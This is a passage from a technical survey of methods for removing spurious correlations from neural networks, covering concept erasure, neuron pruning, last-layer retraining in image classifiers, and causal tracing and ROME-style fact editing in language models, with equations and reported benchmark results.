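However, while every eraser needs examples labeled with the attribute, a balanced one also needs bird labels and enough pictures from the rare groups. Waterbirds has only a few dozen training images of waterbirds on land. Balancing also complicates testing. On ordinary pictures, a probe can still predict the background with 95% accuracy after a balanced erasure by inferring it from the kind of bird. The test in the first table therefore compares birds of the same kind.

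*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict is general. If label and attribute are correlated, activations that keep a linear signal for the label can't have zero covariance with the attribute both overall and within each label. The paper also derives that, under simplifying assumptions, erasure multiplies the separation between two groups by 1 − β if the pair follows the correlation and by 1 + β if it goes against it, where β is the difference in how common the label is with and without the attribute. In the bird example, β is 0.9, so the factors are 0.1 and 1.9.

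They tested this on chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. β was about 0.77. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
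| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Their own variant, in the last column, removes only the differences that remain between patients with the same diagnosis. It recovered about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss and hid the tube about as well, though neither method hid it completely. On 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs, the variant had a clear advantage only where the correlation was strong. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement in 2020, training each INLP probe on examples from a single class.

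### When the probe finds the wrong direction

INLP has a further weakness. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on the core feature even under ideal conditions, where the core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates and the spurious coordinates alone predict the attribute perfectly. This happens because training favors a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the core feature helps increase the distance to those few examples, the probe will use it, even if accuracy doesn't improve.

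Suppose that a background probe in the two-neuron network settles on the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting it out turns the bird neuron into

c − 0.6(0.6c + 0.8s) = 0.64c − 0.48s

The bird signal is weaker, and it now contains some background. Later rounds can't undo the mixing, and with enough rounds INLP can erase everything.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the spurious attribute, so the attribute couldn't help predict the label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing in every version of the data where label and attribute were correlated. Stopping INLP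 early wasn't safe either. In an artificial task with 80% agreement between label and attribute, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the attribute shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

They found similar failures in adversarial removal, which trains the network and a probe against each other. They recommend running any removal method on a clean classifier first, and they propose a score for the reliance that remains:

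ψ = |1 − (accuracy on minority examples) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples)|

If a clean classifier gets 90% of the minority examples right and the edited one gets 45%, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means the edited classifier does as well as the clean one.

Later methods try to protect the core feature explicitly. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) train one probe for the background and another for the bird at the same time, forcing their directions to right angles. They report better results than earlier erasers on Waterbirds and two other datasets. The constraint suits the two-neuron network, but where the real directions overlap, the method can find only parts of them that don't overlap.

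*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which makes the representation's covariance with the attribute zero while keeping its covariance with the task label unchanged. In the two-neuron example, SPLICE only multiplies what LEACE leaves, c − 0.9s, by 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The bird signal regains its strength, but the background in it grows by the same factor. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove more generally that all erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if an engineer refits the last layer without penalizing large weights.

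The choice of eraser matters more when the last layer stays fixed, as it usually does in language models. In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in how stereotypically male a profession is multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79. For words that really do indicate gender, such as "waitress", the figure was 15.71 originally, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE weakened this useful signal from 19.02 to 13.43, though LEACE weakened it more.

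Nonlinear erasers face the same basic limit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that if the content worth keeping itself reveals the attribute, no method can both erase the attribute and preserve the content perfectly. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, reduces the damage by allowing only edits that keep the activations close to those that natural inputs produce.

### Why accuracy can fall even after a perfect removal

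Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature is a separate input that can be deleted without affecting anything else, and the core features fully determine the right answer. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

Their example has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so s adds no information beyond the core features. The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), for which s = 1 and y = 2.

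Many sets of weights fit one example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in simple linear models. Without s, this solution puts a weight of 2 on z₁, for a sum of 4. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of 2. The trained model therefore uses s even though z₁ alone would fit the example.

Substituting the definition of s shows what the second model predicts for other inputs:

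z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

| Input z | Right answer | Model with s | Model without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃. The model without s gives them zero weight, while the model with s derives their weights from the spurious feature, which happens to be right for z₂ and wrong for z₃. Removing s therefore increases error on inputs that vary mainly in z₂ and reduces it on inputs that vary mainly in z₃. If the two vary independently around zero, removal raises the average squared error whenever the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

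This comparison is between two separately trained models. Removing s from the model trained with it, without retraining, would leave only the weight of 1 on z₁, so the model would output 1 instead of 2 even on its training example.

The photographs of celebrities with lipstick and earrings show the same uneven effect. When Khani and Liang trained the network without the earrings input, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people who wore only earrings but fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people who wore both. They also proved that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error even when the feature and the label are independent, so collecting balanced data isn't a guaranteed remedy. The effect also depends on how the core features vary in directions that the training data don't cover.

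Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a second regression example, a model gave two spurious features a weight of 2/3 each, and deleting one raised the other's weight to 1. On the celebrity photographs, a network correctly classified 37.0% of the people wearing only earrings when it had hair color as an extra input, and 33.3% when it didn't.

Since the cause is a shortage of training data, more data should help. In an artificial task with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious input did shrink as the training set grew. The additional data don't need labels. Khani and Liang had the model with the spurious input label 50,000 new photographs, then trained a second model, without that input, on both those labels and the original ones. In the linear case, the second model provably makes the same predictions as the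 first. On the photographs, its average accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.5% for the model that used earrings and 82.5% for the one trained without them on the original labels alone.

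## Finding and cutting spurious neurons in image classifiers

Khani and Liang could delete the earrings feature because the network received it as a separate input. An image classifier receives the background of a photograph, or a colored patch beside a skin lesion, as pixels along with the rest of the image. Anyone who wants to remove such a feature from a trained classifier first has to find the neurons or weights that carry it.

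### Scoring neurons by what they respond to

Le and colleagues devised a measure for this, the neuron spurious score or s-score. They applied it to the last layer of neurons before the output, as follows:

1. Take a training image j and mark the pixels that belong to the spurious feature. This gives a mask mⱼ, with ones on the colored patch and zeros elsewhere.
2. Compute a heatmap of the parts of the image that drive neuron i, using a standard visualization method called Grad-CAM.
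3. Set heatmap values above a threshold to one and the rest to zero. Call the result bᵢⱼ.
4. Work out what share of this hot region lies inside the mask.
5. Average that share over N images (50 in their experiments).

As a formula, with both sums running over pixels:

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [ Σ bᵢⱼmⱼ / Σ bᵢⱼ ]

If the hot region covers 200 pixels and 150 of them are on the patch, that image contributes 0.75.

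ResNet18 is a convolutional network, which scans images with small filters. In one trained on the ISIC skin lesions, the scores ran from 0 to 0.8. The heatmaps of neurons above 0.7 consistently covered the patch, and those of neurons below 0.2 covered the lesion. The heatmaps of neurons in between covered one or the other, depending on the picture. So some neurons responded to the spurious feature alone, and others responded to both features.

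Le and colleagues found no clear set of spurious-only neurons in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. This kind of network divides the image into square tiles and passes information between them through components called attention heads. ViT-B/16's average score on ISIC was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the ResNet18. Its heatmaps were also more spread out, which lowers the score regardless of what the neurons encode, so part of the difference may come from the method.

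Scores from the two datasets also aren't comparable. A hot region placed at random would score, on average, the share of the picture that the spurious feature covers, and that share is much larger for a Waterbirds background than for a small patch. In addition, the score measures what a neuron responds to, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

### Switching off the high scorers

To test whether the patch neurons mattered, Le and colleagues set the output weights of all neurons scoring above 0.7 to zero. They then repeated the test after training the last layer further on data in which all groups were equally common. The table gives the accuracy on each group:

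| | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Patch neurons off | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Last layer retrained | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Patch neurons off, last layer retrained | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Switching off the patch neurons raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.40 without retraining and from 0.51 to 0.56 with it. Part of the gain without retraining arose because the network classified lesions as malignant slightly more often in general. Accuracy rose by two points on malignant lesions without a patch and fell by two on benign ones without a patch. The gap in accuracy between malignant lesions with and without a patch therefore narrowed only from 20 points to 19. Retraining alone widened the gap to 24 points, and also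 switching off the patch neurons reduced it to 21.

The neurons with middling scores probably explain why the cut did so little. They carry information about both the patch and the lesion, so switching them off would reduce accuracy. Le and colleagues concluded that they could find some of the important neurons but not all of them, because they didn't know how the neurons interact. At the level of single neurons, this network's information about the patch looks distributed and partly entangled with its information about the lesion, as expected from the argument.

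### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues don't look for spurious neurons at all. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes how the network combines its neurons:

1. Train the network on the biased data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Build a small balanced dataset by keeping every image from the rarest group and drawing equally many from each of the others.
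4. Train a new last layer on the balanced data, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero.

They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

The method assumes that the frozen layers already represent the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It also needs enough examples labeled for both the core and the spurious feature. The spurious feature does not need its own neurons, as the earlier two-neuron bird classifier showed.

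Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on two image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. MultiNLI is a sentence-contradiction task like the one described earlier, and its spurious features are negation words. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
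|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, and reweighting existing neurons did about as well. This is strong evidence that networks don't inevitably mix core and spurious features together, at least on these benchmarks.

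It also worked on the vision transformer in which Le and colleagues found no clear spurious-only neurons, raising worst-group accuracy from 0.16 to 0.76 on ISIC and from 0.66 to 0.86 on Waterbirds. Apparently, the core feature can remain readable even when a spurious feature is spread over many neurons.

But the assumption about the frozen layers can fail. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures without the usual textures, while a network trained on such pictures from the start reached 81.4%. Some useful information may also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on features from all layers and reported significant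 gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### What last-layer retraining leaves behind

DFR leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they keep all their information about the spurious feature.

It is harder to tell whether the new last layer still uses some of that information. In Le and colleagues' ISIC network, DFR set 80% of the last-layer weights to zero and raised worst-group accuracy from 0.37 to 0.71. The average s-score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39, so DFR had not mainly removed the patch neurons. Le and colleagues took this as a sign that DFR recombines neurons without eliminating the correlation. But the average ignores the size and sign of the weights, which can make neurons that respond to the patch cancel each other out, as in the two-neuron example.

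Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined individual neurons in a ResNet50 after DFR. Some neurons that kept a large weight responded to the center of the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Heatmaps for the whole classifier still covered the patch in some images, though less strongly than the lesion.

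After DFR, the classifier was more accurate on both malignant and benign lesions when they had a patch, although a patch should make no difference. It recognized 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch but only 85.8% of those without one. For benign lesions, the figures were 95.8% and 77.7%. This may be because the patches on benign lesions were real, while the researchers had pasted in those on malignant ones. If the new last layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, it replaced one spurious correlation with another.

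Information left in the earlier layers also makes it easy for the bias to return. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze a CelebA network that had been trained with group DRO and had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, then trained a new last layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% of a network trained in the ordinary way. A probe could still tell men from women with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues caution that neither result shows that the original last layer relied on gender.

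When they added a training penalty that pulls together the average activations of men and women with the same hair color, the fresh last layer reached 64.1% and the probe fell to 72.2%. DFR lacks this protection because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so retraining the last layer on the original data in the original way should restore the old reliance.

### Neurons that hold the exceptions

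*The Silent Majority* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing a few neurons can have a large effect. The researchers trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and counted each convolutional channel (the output of one filter) as a neuron. For each group of training images, they calculated how sensitive the loss was to each neuron's weights. They then set the one, two or three most sensitive neurons to zero and measured how much accuracy on that group's training images changed.

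The largest shift in a minority group was 11.96 percentage points, from switching off two neurons, compared with 2.15 points in a majority group, from switching off three. Choosing the neurons with the largest weights gave a similar pattern, as did replacing the chosen weights with small random numbers.

These neurons help the network classify exceptions to the correlation, such as landbirds on water, and You and colleagues believe that the neurons memorize these examples. They believe the whole network memorizes the majority examples, which follow the correlation. Finding these neurons therefore doesn't contradict the argument that the correlation has no precise location. Cutting them out would leave the correlation in place and remove some of what counteracts it.

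The evidence for memorization is also weaker than the percentages make it look. Before any cut, the network correctly classified only 47.83% of the training images of landbirds on water and 69.64% of those of waterbirds on land, so it had not memorized most of the landbirds on water. That group has only 184 training images, so a shift of 11.96 points is 22 images. About the same number, 23, would produce a shift of only 2.15 points in the smaller majority group, which has 1,057 images.

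Damage anywhere in the network may also change predictions on minority pictures more easily than on majority ones. If a network gets about half of a group right, many of those pictures are probably near the decision boundary, so a small change can flip their predicted labels, while most majority pictures are far from it. Adding noise or random weights to the same neurons doesn't rule out this explanation.

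You et al. also used these neurons to improve a network. At each stage of further training, they made a copy without the top 0.01% of neurons and trained the full network to produce activations similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. The result depended heavily on the settings. With ten rounds of this training instead of twenty, accuracy was only 55.0%. Because the procedure retrains the network, the improvement is little evidence of what cutting the neurons alone would achieve.

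### Changing a single weight

The smallest successful edit so far comes from Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*. They treat the spurious feature as if it were a class of its own:

1. Copy the trained network and give the copy a new last layer.
2. Freeze the rest of the copy and train the new layer to recognize the spurious feature, such as a water background.
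3. Score each weight in that layer. A high score means that the connection is very active for the spurious feature, that the loss is sensitive to it, and that it is not equally active for everything else.
4. Change the corresponding weight in the original network.

Suppose that w is the list of weights for one output and wⱼ is the weight to edit. The full edit replaces wⱼ with

wⱼ* = −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

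which turns the classifier's decision boundary at right angles to its old position. In practice this is far too strong, so they move only a fraction r of the way:

new weight = r·wⱼ* + (1 − r)·wⱼ

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs in changing surroundings) | 62.1% | 78.3% |

On Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 24.4 points to 1.9. The edit therefore meets the small-cut condition better than any other method here, and the network kept most of its useful ability.

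Changing one weight can cancel a correlation that is spread over many, so the edit's effect doesn't show that the network had stored the correlation in one weight. If ‖w‖² is 1 and wⱼ is 0.1, the full edit changes wⱼ to −19.9, and an edit with r = 0.02 changes it to about −0.3. Both edits reverse the weight's sign. Suppose that ten neurons respond to water and each adds 0.1 to the score for "waterbird". Changing one of those weights from 0.1 to −0.9 brings the total to zero, although all ten neurons still respond to water and nine still raise the score.

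Cutting a neuron works only if it responds mainly to the spurious feature. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones and then tried to remove each digit in turn. They succeeded with every digit except 3, which they suspect was entangled with 8 because the two share features.

The method also requires knowing what the spurious feature is and having data to train the copy on (16,788 images for Waterbirds, 202,599 for CelebA and 749 for MetaShift). Hakemi and colleagues say they need no group labels for the original training data, but they choose r by checking when another group becomes the worst one, which requires at least some images labeled for both features. As r increases, the edit eventually ruins the classifier.

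### Keeping a subnetwork

Earlier work removed most of the network and kept the part that didn't rely on the spurious feature. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) explained in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* why ordinary pruning, which deletes the weights that matter least for accuracy, doesn't isolate that part.

In their example, a simple classifier has one core input, which always matches the label, and many spurious inputs, each of which matches it with probability p. Let π be the probability of keeping the core weight, πᵢ that of keeping spurious weight i, and αᵢ the size of that spurious weight relative to the core one. Their upper limit on the training error falls as this quantity rises:

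π + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ

If p is 0.95, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.9, so keeping a spurious weight helps almost as much as keeping a core weight of the same size. On test data where p is 0.5, the factor is zero and the spurious weights don't help. An algorithm that prunes on biased data therefore tends to keep them. The remedy is to prune on data with more examples that contradict the correlation, enough to bring the factor to zero.

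Park and colleagues find such examples without labels for the spurious feature. They train a second network to exaggerate its bias and collect the training images it gets wrong. Then they freeze the main network's weights and learn which ones to keep, giving extra importance to the collected images.

Park, Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each kind of object usually comes with a particular defect, such as blur or frost. They report in the appendix that when 5% of the training images broke this pattern, pruning about 90% of the weights raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 45.66% to 60.24%. An ordinary pruning method that removed as many weights gave 44.21%. On the normal version of CIFAR-10, their method reduced accuracy only from 86.76% to 86.32%.

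So a biased network can contain a much smaller one that is less biased. This counts against the claim that spurious and useful weights are inseparable, but deleting nine tenths of the weights is a large cut, and choosing which weights to keep by gradient descent is itself a form of training. The training data must also include some examples that break the spurious correlation, because the method relies on a second network to find them.

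Le and colleagues applied a related method, PruSC, to their ISIC network. It removed 48% of the network, raised worst-group accuracy from 0.37 to 0.73 and lowered the average s-score from 0.40 to 0.18. DFR had reached nearly the same accuracy with almost no change in the s-score, so PruSC seems to have removed more of the spurious feature itself.

In another test, they learned which weights to keep from training data without any patches. The resulting subnetwork did almost equally well with and without a patch, so pruning had largely removed the network's reliance on it. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%. The weights that encoded the patch apparently helped to recognize cancer too, though pruning this many weights might have lowered accuracy anyway.

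### Heads and directions in vision transformers

In vision transformers, attention heads are another candidate for removal. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 heads of a ViT-Base/16 for one that attends to the text stamped on chest X-rays. One head concentrated more on the corner with the text than on the lungs in 62% of 200 images. When they painted over the text in those images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52, while in the other images it barely changed.

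They then switched the head off in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The classifier's answer changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the rest. When they switched off two more heads, the answer changed for 9.8% and 11.7% of the two groups, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the network stores the text redundantly in many components.

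That is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers found the head in a network trained on ordinary photographs, then switched it off in classifiers that others had trained further on X-rays. The cut would also have had no special effect if those classifiers didn't use the text for their diagnoses. The researchers picked the two extra heads for their narrowly focused attention, which a head can have without reading text.

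Directions have given better results than heads. To find them, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on every layer, so that a few active features stand in for the layer's activations. Each feature is a direction that can run across many neurons. For a given image, the method estimates how strongly each feature affects the features in the next layer and, through them, the score for a class. It multiplies three numbers: how sensitive the class score is to the later feature, how sensitive the later feature is to the earlier one, and how far the earlier one is from its median. The strongest connections form a readable diagram.

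In ImageNet, for example, photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti. The diagram for one such photograph showed that the network's "freight car" feature drew on three features in the layer below, for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and the spurious features of six other classes.

Switching off one feature per class, found from a single image, made the class score better at separating pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the spurious feature. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, the result rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, which analyzes all the training images of a class, reached 0.917, so the single-image method achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

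Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. This is a weak test for side effects, because the seven classes are less than 1% of ImageNet's thousand, so even serious damage to them would hardly change overall accuracy. The method also needed a person to recognize the spurious feature in the diagram, and earlier research had established that these seven classes had one.

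## Locating facts and associations in language models

Most of the experiments on image classifiers searched for one known feature, but a language model has many layers and learns an enormous number of associations. To find where it stores them, researchers have mostly studied facts, such as the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris. This association is true, but gradient descent learns spurious ones by the same rule. Facts are also convenient to test, because researchers can use a short prompt with a single right answer. If a fact has a precise location in the network, a spurious correlation might have one too.

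A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and every layer adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, passes the results through a fixed function to get its neurons' activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix, W.

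### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out which of these steps recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses much of its information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
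3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of that state is the amount of probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state to its value from the noise-free run, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. States in the last layers, at the end of the prompt, also had large effects, which is expected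 because the model produces its answer there.

In a further test, the researchers restored a state but held the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Information about the subject therefore seems to pass through the middle-layer MLPs before it helps produce the answer.

From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when the model reaches the last token of the subject, MLPs in the middle layers look up what it has learned about that subject, and attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This would narrow a fact's location only to the middle layers, because they also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. According to *But is it really in Rome*, a blog post that examines the tracing method, the original code restores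 ten layers at a time, so it can't attribute a fact to just one.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts by editing one MLP. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the matrix W as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is the pattern of neuron activations for a subject, and its value is the output that carries what the model has learned about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

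1. Find the key. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, and average the neuron activations at the subject's last token. Call the result k\*.
2. Find a new value. Use gradient descent to search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

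The last step has an exact formula:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that records how keys vary together, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. For another subject with key k, the edit changes the output by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is the share of the edit that spills over to the other subject.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two subjects, the Eiffel Tower with the key (2, 1) and the Louvre with the key (2, −1). Without C in the formula, 3/5 of any edit to the Eiffel Tower would spill over to the Louvre. The two keys overlap because both have a large first coordinate, and C corrects for this. Here C is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so the numerator becomes 4/4 − 1/1 = 0 and the edit leaves the Louvre unchanged. A layer that stores more subjects than it has neurons can't avoid spillover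 entirely. Hinton and colleagues described this interference in 1986.

After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts, up from 22.2%. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence that the location ROME edits is special.

*But is it really in Rome* also describes what these edits leave unchanged, mostly in GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote as if the tower were there whenever the prompt contained the tower's name. But a prompt about Rome produced text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still brought up the Eiffel Tower. An edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English had no effect when the prompt identified her only by one of her films. An edit about where cheese comes from didn't affect "fromage" but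 did affect some other cheeses.

These are informal tests on small models, and Meng and colleagues never aimed to revise everything connected with a fact. But removing a spurious correlation is more demanding, because the model has to stop relying on it in every context that triggers it, including those the engineer didn't think of.

### Tracing does not predict where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a false one. They repeated the edit at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and measured its success as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

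rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

They also expressed the tracing effect as a fraction. For one prompt about the Space Needle, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A tracing effect of 0.5 would mean that restoring the states raised the probability back to about 0.46.

At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each quantity could explain, on a scale from 0 to 1:

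| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures may understate how well tracing predicts edit success. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict.

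The conclusion still held in harder tests. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and four other goals, including erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation. Although this left much of the variation unexplained, adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most in an artificial task where the model had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, as in tracing itself. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, another set of facts and another way of locating them. All the tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

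Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. An edit to a different layer can override them because each layer adds its output to the same hidden state. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together raise the score of "Paris" five points above that of "Rome". If an edit to layer 6 adds six points to "Rome" and the later layers still add what they did before, the answer will change, but the old association will remain in the model's weights.

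Causal tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact while answering, and Hase and colleagues still consider it informative about that. But it doesn't identify where a change to the model would be most effective at changing the answer.

### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often edit a few components of a model, see the expected change in behavior, and conclude that those components encode that behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how this inference can go wrong.

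Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and took the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the location of truthfulness. The original edit adds a fixed direction to the output of each chosen head, the difference between its average activations for true and for false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same kind of edit on 16 random heads, tested in 16 different draws, worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect, suggesting that the choice of heads mattered.

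But this edit isn't the best possible one, and it favors the chosen heads because it uses the same activation statistics that picked them out. Those statistics are noisy in heads where the probe did badly. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best edit at a given set of heads. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training across all the heads, but the best edit at 16 random heads often worked just as well.

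When the search was repeated with one head at a time, five of 24 randomly drawn heads could each match the effect of training across all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. An edit to less than 0.1% of the heads can therefore control a behavior that isn't located there in any useful sense, since several other heads would work equally well. The heads chosen by the probes kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than the text it writes.

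Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone provides little or no evidence of where a behavior is located. But their experiment tests producing a behavior, which may be possible by editing any of many places in a network. Removing a behavior can be harder, because parts of the network that the edit doesn't reach may keep producing it. Comparison with random components is useful in both cases. If switching off ten chosen neurons removes a correlation, researchers should also report what happens when they switch off ten random ones.

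### Different neurons for different wordings

Other researchers look for a fact in individual neurons. They score each MLP neuron by its influence on the right answer and call the highest scorers the fact's knowledge neurons. If the fact is stored in particular neurons, the same ones should score highest for every wording of the question.

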